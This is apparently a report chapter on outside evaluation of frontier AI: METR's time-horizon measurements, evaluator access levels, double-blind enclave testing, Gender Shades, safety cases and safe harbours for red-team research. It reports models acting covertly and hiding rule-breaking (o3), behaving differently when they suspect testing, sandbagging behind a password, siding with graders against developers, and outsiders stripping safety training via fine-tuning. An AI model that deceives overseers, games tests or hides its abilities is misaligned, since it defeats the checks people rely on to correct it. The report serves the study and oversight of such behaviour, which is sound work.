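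Evaluators often use another language model to grade a chatbot's answers, and they should test this grader by comparing its marks with human judgements on a representative sample. Automatic grading can also lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score easily. For example, they might check whether a medical chatbot wrote "call an ambulance" but not whether a frightened patient would have understood the rest of the message, which is much harder to assess.

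To compare models fairly, an evaluator should grade them all in the same way but does not always have to use the same prompt. To find the most a model can do, the evaluator may need to adapt the prompt to that model, a process called capability elicitation. Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, and tuning too much to one test can distort the result. The International Network asks evaluators to record every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

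A new evaluator who followed this sensible advice would avoid many of the errors above. But the guide excludes red-teaming, tests of AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, and the interpretation of results. Most of the hard questions about frontier models fall into those categories, so an evaluator could follow every step and still not know whether a model was dangerous.

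### How weak the science of testing still is

In autumn 2026, Huo reported for NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remained about the state of the science. Krywko found in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems were evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

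METR's best-known measurement illustrates the difficulty. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that it would complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. METR gives the model many tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. For an 80 per cent chance, (t/h)ᵝ must equal 1/4, so t is h divided by 4 to the power 1/β. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the model's 80 per cent horizon is 4 hours. If β is 0.5, it is only 1 hour.

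The time horizon is easy to understand but hard to measure accurately. Timing people on long tasks is expensive, and as of January 2026 METR had done so for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its set estimated to take eight hours or more. It used estimates for the other 26.

The set was also running short of tasks that the best models fail, which METR needs to locate the point where a model fails half the time. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out in April that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

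Results also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In March, METR (2026) reported that leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15 per cent of the set, cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40 per cent. METR thought the model's high scores on those tasks were probably legitimate rather than a result of contamination.

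Outsiders have been able to check METR's calculations because it publishes its data and code. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. Individual horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

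The trend is therefore better established than any single figure. This reassures forecasters more than assessors, who usually have to say whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new set of tasks, including longer ones and some that require judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In one of the judgement tasks, models designed an evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

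METR has only a few judgement tasks so far, and most of the human completion times in the new set are again estimates. Judgement tasks also need skilled people to mark them, so testing will probably require more expertise as models improve, even if software takes over the routine parts.

Test tasks also differ from ordinary work. Faisal cites an analysis by the author and investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published. At an 80 per cent success rate, Naam put the horizon for real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, or roughly 5 and 11 hours. The comparison involves some adjustment and the exact ratios may be wrong, but a large gap is not surprising. METR says its tasks are much "cleaner" than most real work, and that its human times are closer to those of a new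 hire than of someone who knows the project.

### How to certify competence

A hospital that hires an assessor for a medical chatbot can't easily tell whether the assessor is any good. Someone else could certify the people who do the assessments, accredit the organisations that employ them, or approve the methods they use.

Certifying people would work much as it does for accountants, who pass exams and can lose their licence for misconduct. But nobody has all the skills that a frontier audit requires, and a certified individual may work for a firm that allows too little time. Accrediting a firm covers the whole team, including how the firm supervises subcontractors and handles conflicts of interest, but the accreditor needs an agreed standard to check it against. Approving methods would make results easier to compare, but the methods can go out of date very quickly. METR released its enlarged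 set of tasks on 29 January 2026, and 99 days later it warned about results above 16 hours.

The UK government considered all three routes in its 2025 roadmap and favoured starting with people, mainly because the technical standards needed for the other two were still immature. It planned to begin by convening a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, which could later become the basis for a certification or registration scheme. California has since legislated for a registry of AI auditors. The International Network, of which the UK is a member, has published a guide to automated testing. The guide could form part of a syllabus but is not a way to certify assessors.

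The main objection to certifying assessors early is that it could entrench poor methods. Firms that have paid to train their staff in a method will resist changing it, and buyers may go on asking for the certificate long after better tests exist. Supporters can reply that a scheme can examine lasting skills, such as checking an automatic grader against human judgement, rather than name particular tests, and that certificates can expire so that holders have to keep up. Waiting also has a drawback, because buyers who can't recognise good work will tend to choose the cheapest.

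The reply is convincing for statistics, security and audit practice, which have established bodies of knowledge and, in some cases, professional qualifications that a scheme could adopt. It is much weaker for judging whether humans might lose control of a model, because examiners would have to mark answers to questions on which experts still disagree.

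## What assessors need to see: models, information and time

Even an audit team with all the necessary skills can judge only what the company lets it see. In *Who checks what AI can do?* (August 2026), Holz pointed out that the results of tests on unreleased models mostly stay inside the companies that ran them.

A company can grant assessors some kinds of access without others. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into access to the model, information about the model, and time to evaluate it. An evaluator who has a month but no internal documents may miss different problems from one who has every document but only three days.

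### Access to the model

An evaluator with no access before release can test only the released product, so the public is already exposed to any danger the evaluator finds. The product's filters and refusals hide what the underlying model can do, and query limits make it hard to collect enough answers for reliable statistics.

Black-box access means that the evaluator can send the model inputs and read its outputs but cannot look inside. Granting this access before release leaves the developer time to fix any problems the evaluator finds. The developer can make the access much more informative, without revealing any internals, by switching off the filters that screen questions and answers or by supplying a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. If an ordinary model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the evaluator can't tell whether it could have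 done so. Testing the helpful-only version usually settles the question. The developer can also share the model's raw chain of thought, the text it generates while working towards an answer, which sometimes shows that a wrong answer was deliberate.

Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, show how a behaviour developed. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a study in which Apollo Research tested checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an early checkpoint sided with its grader against the developer's wishes 40 per cent of the time, and a late one did so 87 per cent of the time. An evaluator with only the final version would have missed the increase. Until recently, outside evaluators often got only that version, shortly before release, according to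 Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. A log-probability is the logarithm of one of these. Suppose the medical chatbot could answer a question about chest pain with a dangerous five-token reply, and the probabilities of the tokens, in order, are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. The probability of the whole reply is their product:

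0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0001

An evaluator who could only ask the question would see this reply about once in 10,000 attempts, and would have a 90 per cent chance of not seeing it in the first 1,000. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can score the reply in one pass by adding five numbers. But that score covers only one exact wording, and a chatbot can phrase the same bad advice in thousands of ways.

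Grey-box access can also include activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Evaluators can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in these numbers, such as one that appears when the model interprets a situation as a test. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples the evaluator chooses, can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts do not.

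White-box access lets the evaluator inspect and change all of this. A gradient shows how much, and in which direction, a result would change if each number in the model or its input were altered slightly. An evaluator looking for a prompt that defeats the safeguards can use gradients to find promising changes instead of guessing. The evaluator can also suppress a pattern of activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes, and can choose what fine-tuning rewards and penalises by writing a custom loss function. It can test the filters separately from the model.

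In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, report that many evaluators do receive a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for certain high-stakes tests. They add that this access tends to go to people with close ties to the developer, including its employees. Charnock and colleagues relied on public information, so they may not have known of private arrangements.

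### Information about the model

Charnock and colleagues sort the information a company can share into four kinds, each with three levels of disclosure. In the table, "dual-use" describes material with both legitimate and harmful uses.

| Kind of information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics and sources the company left out, and dual-use topics it included | The share of dual-use material, and an estimate of how much got past the filters | A full breakdown, the methods of collection and filtering, and controlled searches of the data |
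| Deployment | The model's standing instructions and the tools it can use | Non-public settings for tools and data access | The design of the software around the model |
| Internal tests | The company's statements about its results | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | A list of safeguards and of the types of incident tracked | The design, thresholds and error rates of the filters | The filters themselves, the data used to train refusals, and rules on staff access |

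Minimal information helps an evaluator interpret its own results. If the medical chatbot will not discuss drug doses, its standing instructions may show that the maker told it not to. But the evaluator still has to trust what a company says about its internal tests. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results, which is useful to know but hard to check.

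An evaluator with substantial information can judge how strong the company's evidence is. If the company says only that its chatbot "passed", the evaluator can't tell whether it gave no dangerous answers in 50 independent trials or in 5,000. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 6 per cent in the first case and 0.06 per cent in the second.

Comprehensive information lets the evaluator look for mistakes the company missed. The evaluator might find in full transcripts that an automatic grader accepted bad advice, or that the company ran its tests only with the filters on. If it can search the training data, it can also check whether the test questions appear there.

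### Time to evaluate

With one to three weeks before release, an evaluator can run existing tests and try well-known attacks. Charnock and colleagues say it usually cannot design new tests, build the software a model needs to work through a long task, or repeat a run that failed. All three become more realistic with 20 business days, about four weeks.

In practice, evaluators have often had much less time. Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had one week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025; the paper is inconsistent about which. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had one week. METR needs at least one to two weeks to produce a time horizon with tasks it has already built, so a week's access could end before even a standard measurement was complete.

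Longer evaluations can delay a release and take up more of the developer's staff time. The developer may also keep changing the model during the evaluation, so the version tested may differ too much from the released version for the findings to apply.

Time also affects how useful other kinds of access are. Thousands of pages of documentation are of little use if they arrive two days before the deadline. If evaluators have to work quickly, access to log-probabilities can help because it reduces the number of samples they need. But Charnock and colleagues argue that one kind of access can't fully replace another. A backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves, is very hard to find by querying alone, even for an evaluator who has read all the documentation.

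### Access levels and the EU Code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what this means. According to Charnock and colleagues, it can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". They propose an access level for each, labelled AL1 to AL3. These levels describe only what the evaluator gets, unlike the AI Assurance Levels, which concern confidence in an audit.

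| Level | The Code's wording | Model | Information | Time | Suggested for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | "Best practice" | Black-box, including checkpoints, a helpful-only version, chains of thought and switchable filters | Mostly minimal, with more on safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | "The state of the art" | AL1 plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control of sampling and the filters' responses | AL1 plus internal test methods and deployment settings | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
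| AL3 | "More innovative" | AL2 plus activations, gradients, custom loss functions and the filters themselves | AL2 plus full test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

"Best practice" here means more access than evaluators have often had. The week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls well short of AL1, and Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days. They still consider AL2 "clearly within reach". OpenAI had previously offered fine-tuning and log-probabilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had shown the British and American government institutes several versions of their filters and details of how the filters worked. These were separate arrangements, so they show that each kind of access is feasible, but not that any evaluator has had all of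 them together.

The researchers' matching of the levels to the Code is also their own interpretation, and they acknowledge that others may disagree. Apollo Research disagrees on an important point in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). It wants access to activations to count as the state of the art for tests of whether humans could lose control of a model, whereas Charnock and colleagues leave it until AL3. Apollo notes that the Code already lists activations, gradients and logits among the things a company's own evaluators should have where appropriate, and proposes that outsiders get equivalent access unless the company can show that they don't need it. Apollo performs such evaluations and would benefit from the rule, but without that access outsiders can't check any safety claim that rests on a model's internals.

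### A false negative that deeper access corrected

Apollo's best evidence comes from a joint project with OpenAI on covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it from the user. In the tests, o3 acted covertly 13.2 per cent of the time. Its chain of thought sometimes included speculation that it was being tested, and when the researchers removed this speculation, the rate rose to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such speculation, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent.

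Suppose OpenAI had promised not to release a model that acted covertly more than 20 per cent of the time, a threshold invented for this example. An evaluator who could only query o3 would have reported a rate of 13.2 per cent and passed the model. An evaluator who could also edit its reasoning would have found that the rate rose above 20 per cent when they deleted its statements about being tested. The rate in ordinary use could be different again, because deleting those statements may not remove awareness of the test that the model never wrote down.

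Only a model's activations can reveal suspicions of being tested that it doesn't write down. Anthropic examined the activations of its model Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of this unwritten awareness 6.5 per cent of the time, whereas the model expressed such awareness in words 0.8 per cent of the time. An evaluator who read only the chain of thought would have missed most of these cases.

Whether the missed cases matter depends on where they occur. If a model recognises 6.5 per cent of trials as tests and always behaves well in those, 300 clean trials provide about as much evidence as 280 unrecognised ones, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises only from 1 per cent to 1.07 per cent. But if recognition is concentrated in the few trials about sabotage, those trials may provide almost no evidence. An evaluator needs results for each scenario to tell which is the case.

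### How much deeper access helps

Until early 2026, most published comparisons favoured deeper access. Charnock and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025, some of models with public weights, in which evaluators who could alter or inspect a model found harmful behaviour that prompting alone had missed.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest over sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability. A red team made models that showed their full ability only when a prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated weaker ones so well that black-box tests did not expose them. Fine-tuning did expose them, because training on a single correct worked answer from the same kind of task restored the hidden ability in every sandbagging model. However, this method needs a correct answer to train on, which may not exist for an open-ended task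 such as planning a new experiment.

*AuditBench* (2026) reported less encouraging results for white-box tools. Researchers trained hidden behaviours, such as flattery, into models and gave an AI agent different tools for finding them. For one group of models, adding white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. For another group, trained differently, the rate stayed at around 34 per cent. The most successful tools were black-box ones that used additional software to question the model.

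All these researchers planted the behaviour they were looking for. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results can vary with how a model learned the planted behaviour, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

For now, the case for letting evaluators fine-tune models and edit the models' reasoning therefore seems stronger than the case for letting them read activations. Many outside evaluators would probably gain more from four weeks of AL2 access than from one week of AL3 access. This could change as tools for interpreting activations improve, and Anthropic's results with Mythos Preview suggest that these tools are already useful for detecting test awareness.

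### Why developers hold back

Developers worry most that someone will steal a model's weights. A thief could run the model without its safeguards and without paying to train it. Even an evaluator who never receives the weights might reconstruct parts of the model from activations and gradients.

Raw scores also reveal something about a model's design. The model calculates its scores for tens of thousands of tokens from a much shorter list of numbers, h, by multiplying that list by a fixed table, W:

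scores = W × h

If h contains d numbers, at most d sets of scores can be independent of one another, however many an attacker collects. By counting the independent sets, the attacker can work out d, one measure of the model's size. Revealing d is far less damaging than losing the weights, but companies treat such details as secret.

Other trade secrets include how a company filters its data and designs the software around its models. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry this knowledge from one to another. Access could also be misused. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to assist with a cyberattack, and a list of ways around a model's filters would be valuable to anyone who stole it. Finally, company staff have to set up the access, answer questions and supervise the work.

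Charnock and colleagues think safeguards already common in other industries can deal with most of this. With a secure interface, the model stays on the developer's servers and the evaluator can request only permitted measurements. Developers have already offered log-probabilities and fine-tuning this way. The interface needs careful design, since even an error message can reveal restricted information. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), researchers gave GPT-6 Astra query-only access to medical prediction models, some with planted flaws. They had to remove file paths and parts of the error messages that might have exposed the flaws, and they still called their tool "a guard and not a security boundary".

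A company can let assessors read documents in a reading room on its premises, with escorts and background checks. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face break-in and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the messages the AI agents had left for one another. But the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, and a reading room doesn't widen the scope. Companies can also issue accounts that expire automatically, show only what the assessor's role requires and record every file opened. These measures are cheap and available now, but assessors will still remember what they read, so companies also rely on confidentiality agreements.

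A company can save staff time by appointing one person to handle the evaluators' requests and by using standard contract terms. These replies make a convincing case for AL2, but a weaker one for full white-box access, because a company can't recall stolen weights the way it can cancel an account.

### Tests that hide both sides' secrets

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because questions a developer sees may end up in its training data, even by accident. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that high-stakes outside tests used to require either the evaluator to hand over its questions or the developer to hand over its weights.

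Trask and colleagues describe avoiding this choice by running the test in a secure enclave, a protected environment on a chip that encrypts everything in its memory. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into it, and the chip uses them to sign a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on, and only then send in the encrypted model and questions. The enclave runs the test, it releases the agreed results, and then the parties shut it down.

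Each side's code may also contain secrets, so either side can hide parts of its code if a program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.

In summer 2026 AVERI used this method to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. The earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK's AISI had used only an old public model, GPT-2, and a small sample of a public biology dataset, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by OpenMined, the non-profit that makes the software. The new pilot was therefore the first to protect real secrets on both sides.

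It still fell short of the design. MINT Research notes that the parties could not inspect or restrict all of Google's code, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. Google's own services also signed and checked the record of what the enclave was running. An enclave's guarantee normally depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding, and here the cloud provider was also the developer being tested. Enclaves can also have ordinary security flaws. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that an audit of an enclave system that processes private messages found 28 problems, eight of them serious enough that attackers could have bypassed its privacy protections.

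The computing overhead is small, below 5 per cent in measurements on the type of chip used. Most of the expense was in legal agreements and code review. The pilot's model fitted on one chip, and the next step is to run larger models across many encrypted chips. AVERI received only the model's answers, so the method protected AVERI's questions but did not let it examine the model's internals. In principle, approved code inside an enclave could also measure activations. Another technique, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, but Charnock and colleagues expect that such tools will need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale.

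### Why access is not evidence

Leading companies have promised outside evaluators much more access, in some cases close to that of employees. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the agreements fall short of what the company's chief executive had pledged. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results of such access useful.

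Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence there is that the test supports the claim. For the claim that o3 seldom acts covertly, the test produced a figure of 13.2 per cent, but the model sometimes suspected that it was being tested. An evaluator with every transcript could still have reported that figure. An experiment that removed the suspicion and measured again showed that the figure was misleading.

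For some risks, including the risk of losing control of AI systems, nobody yet knows which experiment to run. Cotra adds that it is hard to put a confident limit on that risk even a few months ahead. The sandbagging contest shows how this uncertainty can leave an assessor with little to report despite plenty of access. The blue team, whose job was to find the models hiding their ability, could read the models' activations, and its probes showed some promise. But the results were hard to interpret, calibrate and validate, and the team did not trust them.

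## What universities can do without a company's invitation

Reading rooms, secure enclaves and early access to models depend on a company's consent. A university researcher who wants to know how often a medical chatbot misses a heart attack can open an account and describe symptoms to it. The researcher sees only what any customer sees, so the test can't go as deep as an invited audit. But the company has no say over the question, the timing or what the researcher publishes.

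Academics can usually publish without anyone's permission, and they have no AI product to sell. They can study a question for decades, and a large university has cardiologists, statisticians, lawyers and engineers on the same campus. These advantages help them test released products, build public benchmarks, report flaws, and develop methods that other assessors can use.

This sort of work has uncovered some of the best-known weaknesses in released models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists dozens of examples. Outside researchers found that safeguards could fail in languages with little training data, and that customers could remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning it through the company's interface.

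Public benchmarks let anyone repeat a test and compare companies, but a badly chosen one can hide a problem. In the 2010s, developers of face recognition often tested their systems on a set of celebrity photographs. Researchers estimated that the people in it were 77.5 per cent male and 83.5 per cent white. One system scored 97.35 per cent on this set, but that score is weak evidence of how well it recognised black women.

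### The Gender Shades audit

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research examined a related product, software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. They tested services sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

The researchers first needed a better benchmark. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a standard six-point scale, which the researchers simplified to "lighter" and "darker". Politicians mostly face the camera in good light for these portraits, so the products would probably have done worse on ordinary snapshots.

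In spring 2017 Microsoft's product was wrong about 6.3 per cent of the faces, which sounds tolerable. But it was wrong about 20.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 per cent of the benchmark, so they contributed

0.213 × 20.8 ≈ 4.4 percentage points

of the 6.3, or about 70 per cent of all the errors. At IBM and Face++ more than a third of darker-skinned women got the wrong label.

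The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have explained this. So Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. They found the same pattern, and every error Microsoft's product made there was on a darker-skinned woman.

In December 2017 the researchers sent the paper to the three companies with the company names removed, and in February 2018 they published it with the names included. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The table gives the percentage of faces each product got wrong.

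| Product | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 1.6 | 34.5 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 4.4 | 34.7 | 17.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6 | not tested | 22.5 | not tested | 0.0 |
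| Amazon | not tested | 8.7 | not tested | 31.4 | not tested | 0.0 |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months. IBM took 66 days, Microsoft 189 and Face++ 190. Raji and Buolamwini think that naming several competitors at once put pressure on each of them, because none wanted to be the only one that had done nothing.

That is plausible, but the comparison can't quite prove it. Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The named companies might also have tuned their products to this benchmark, since the paper included enough detail for anyone to rebuild it. Still, the unnamed companies' 2018 results look much more like the named companies' results before the audit than after it, and few AI audits have any before-and-after figures.

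IBM also ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the 17 per cent that the outsiders measured. IBM had counted only the answers to which its software assigned a confidence of at least 99 per cent. IBM's figure may have been genuine, but a customer who read only that figure would have had a very different idea of the product.

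The improvements did not carry over to every use of the technology. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, including many that judge whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones.

Civil-liberties groups and members of Congress cited Gender Shades in campaigns against police use of facial recognition. In June 2020 IBM left the market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police without a federal law. These decisions came during nationwide protests against racism, which were probably the more immediate cause.

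### York's BIG argument

Universities also develop methods for others to use. Examples include Carnegie Mellon's assurance prototype and the University of York's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and other industries adopted them after disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion and the Grenfell Tower fire. A regulator using this approach sets a goal and leaves the operator to show how it will meet that goal, which suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

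In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) noticed that researchers were writing two kinds of safety case for AI. One kind covered a single narrow component, such as software that spots pedestrians. The other covered whether a frontier model had dangerous capabilities, with little attention to where people would use it. The York team wanted a single argument to connect the two.

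BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Making an argument balanced means weighing safety openly against other values, such as privacy and fairness. Making it integrated means linking the ethical, social and technical reasoning, so that a change in one shows up in the others. Making it grounded means following established safety practice, which starts from the ways a system could hurt someone and puts the most effort into the largest risks.

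A BIG argument for the medical chatbot would have four parts:

- The ethics argument covers trade-offs and who accepts them. The chatbot could miss fewer heart attacks by sending more healthy people to hospital, and patients and doctors should have a say in how far it goes.
- The system argument covers everything around the model, including the doctor who reviews conversations about chest pain and what happens when that doctor is off sick.
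- The argument for purpose-built models covers any component trained for a single job, such as reading heart traces. Much of it has to justify the choice of training and test data.
- The argument for general-purpose models covers the language model underneath, using evidence from evaluations, audits and red-teaming.

The overall argument depends heavily on the links between its parts. If the system argument relies on the model flagging 99 per cent of conversations about chest pain for the doctor, the model argument has to include evidence for that figure.

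In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, also from York, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the safety cases that AI researchers have sketched for frontier models. In most of these, the reason given for releasing a model is that testers found nothing dangerous in it. In aerospace, they write, a system is safe to deploy because engineers reduced the risk at every stage of its development, not because it didn't crash in testing. They also found a published template that uses only test results to support the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the results to the claim.

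Their criticism is fair, but the advice would be hard to follow. Aircraft engineers know which design choices make a wing stronger, but nobody knows nearly as well which training choices prevent a model from acquiring goals its developer didn't intend. A frontier developer may therefore have little to put in that part of the argument.

Safety cases also have a mixed record. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, an official review criticised how safety cases can become bureaucratic exercises. Habli and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They also accept that industries use safety cases because they seem sensible rather than because anyone has conclusively shown that they work. The BIG argument comes with worked examples but no trial comparing it with other methods. It is probably most useful for exposing gaps in the evidence, though it can't fill them.

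### Why uninvited testing is risky

A researcher who opens an account has to accept the company's terms of service. Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven developers in early 2024 and found that the terms of leading companies prohibited tests of most sensitive flaws, such as attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The companies wrote these rules to stop misuse, but the same rules also apply to a researcher who asks a chatbot for a lethal dose to see whether it refuses.

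Companies can enforce the rule by closing the account. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended people doing public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. It gave no warning or refund, and blocked the artist's email addresses and credit cards. An academic who loses an account may also lose every other project that relies on it.

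Legal action is a less likely but more frightening risk. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue over unauthorised access to a computer, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who bypass technical protections on copyrighted material. Applying either law to someone who tricks a chatbot is complicated. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI sought dismissal partly by alleging that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

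In 2022 the US Justice Department said prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it covers only security research, so a study of whether a medical chatbot treats women's chest pain as less serious than men's might not qualify.

These risks seem to affect what people study. According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers choose milder tests than they otherwise would, or share their findings only with friends. Many work on Meta's Llama models, which they can download and attack on their own computers without risking an account. This work is safe and useful, but it draws attention away from many of the products the public uses. The evidence comes from informal conversations among the researchers and their colleagues, and it leaves out anyone who was too worried to start.

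### The safe-harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from account bans or legal action. Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two such promises. The legal promise is not to sue researchers who follow the company's published rules for testing and reporting flaws, and to treat their research as authorised access. The technical promise is to try not to penalise researchers' accounts, to offer an independently reviewed access programme, to hear appeals and to restore accounts closed by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days.

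In 2024 Anthropic and Meta already had safe harbours for traditional security research, but both reserved "sole discretion" to decide what counted as good faith. Longpre and colleagues wanted to remove that clause because a promise gives researchers little protection if the company can withdraw it whenever it dislikes their findings.

Criminals may claim to be researchers. The legal promise can still be defended, because a court can judge afterwards what someone did, and anyone who sold the flaw or used it to hurt people would lose the protection. The technical promise is harder to defend, because a company that leaves a suspicious account open may give the account's owner something dangerous before anyone reviews the case.

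Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that trusted universities and non-profits could vet researchers in advance. Each institution would get its own access keys to the model, give them to people it trusted and answer for any misuse. Meta has already shared social media data similarly through the University of Michigan. But a university liable for misuse may turn down the most adventurous projects, and someone like the artist Midjourney banned would have to find an institution willing to vouch for an outsider. Longpre and colleagues add that companies might choose only a few partners and leave out their critics.

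More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting safe harbours in March 2024. After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though the exact scope remained unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection, although many prominent developers had promised the White House in 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

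HackerOne (2026), a company that runs reward schemes for people who find security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Ilona Cohen, its chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the new safe harbour built on the Justice Department's policy and on HackerOne's existing safe harbour for security research, which many organisations have adopted. Companies can use the standard text instead of drafting their own, but it protects a researcher only if the model's owner has signed up.

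### Where to report a flaw

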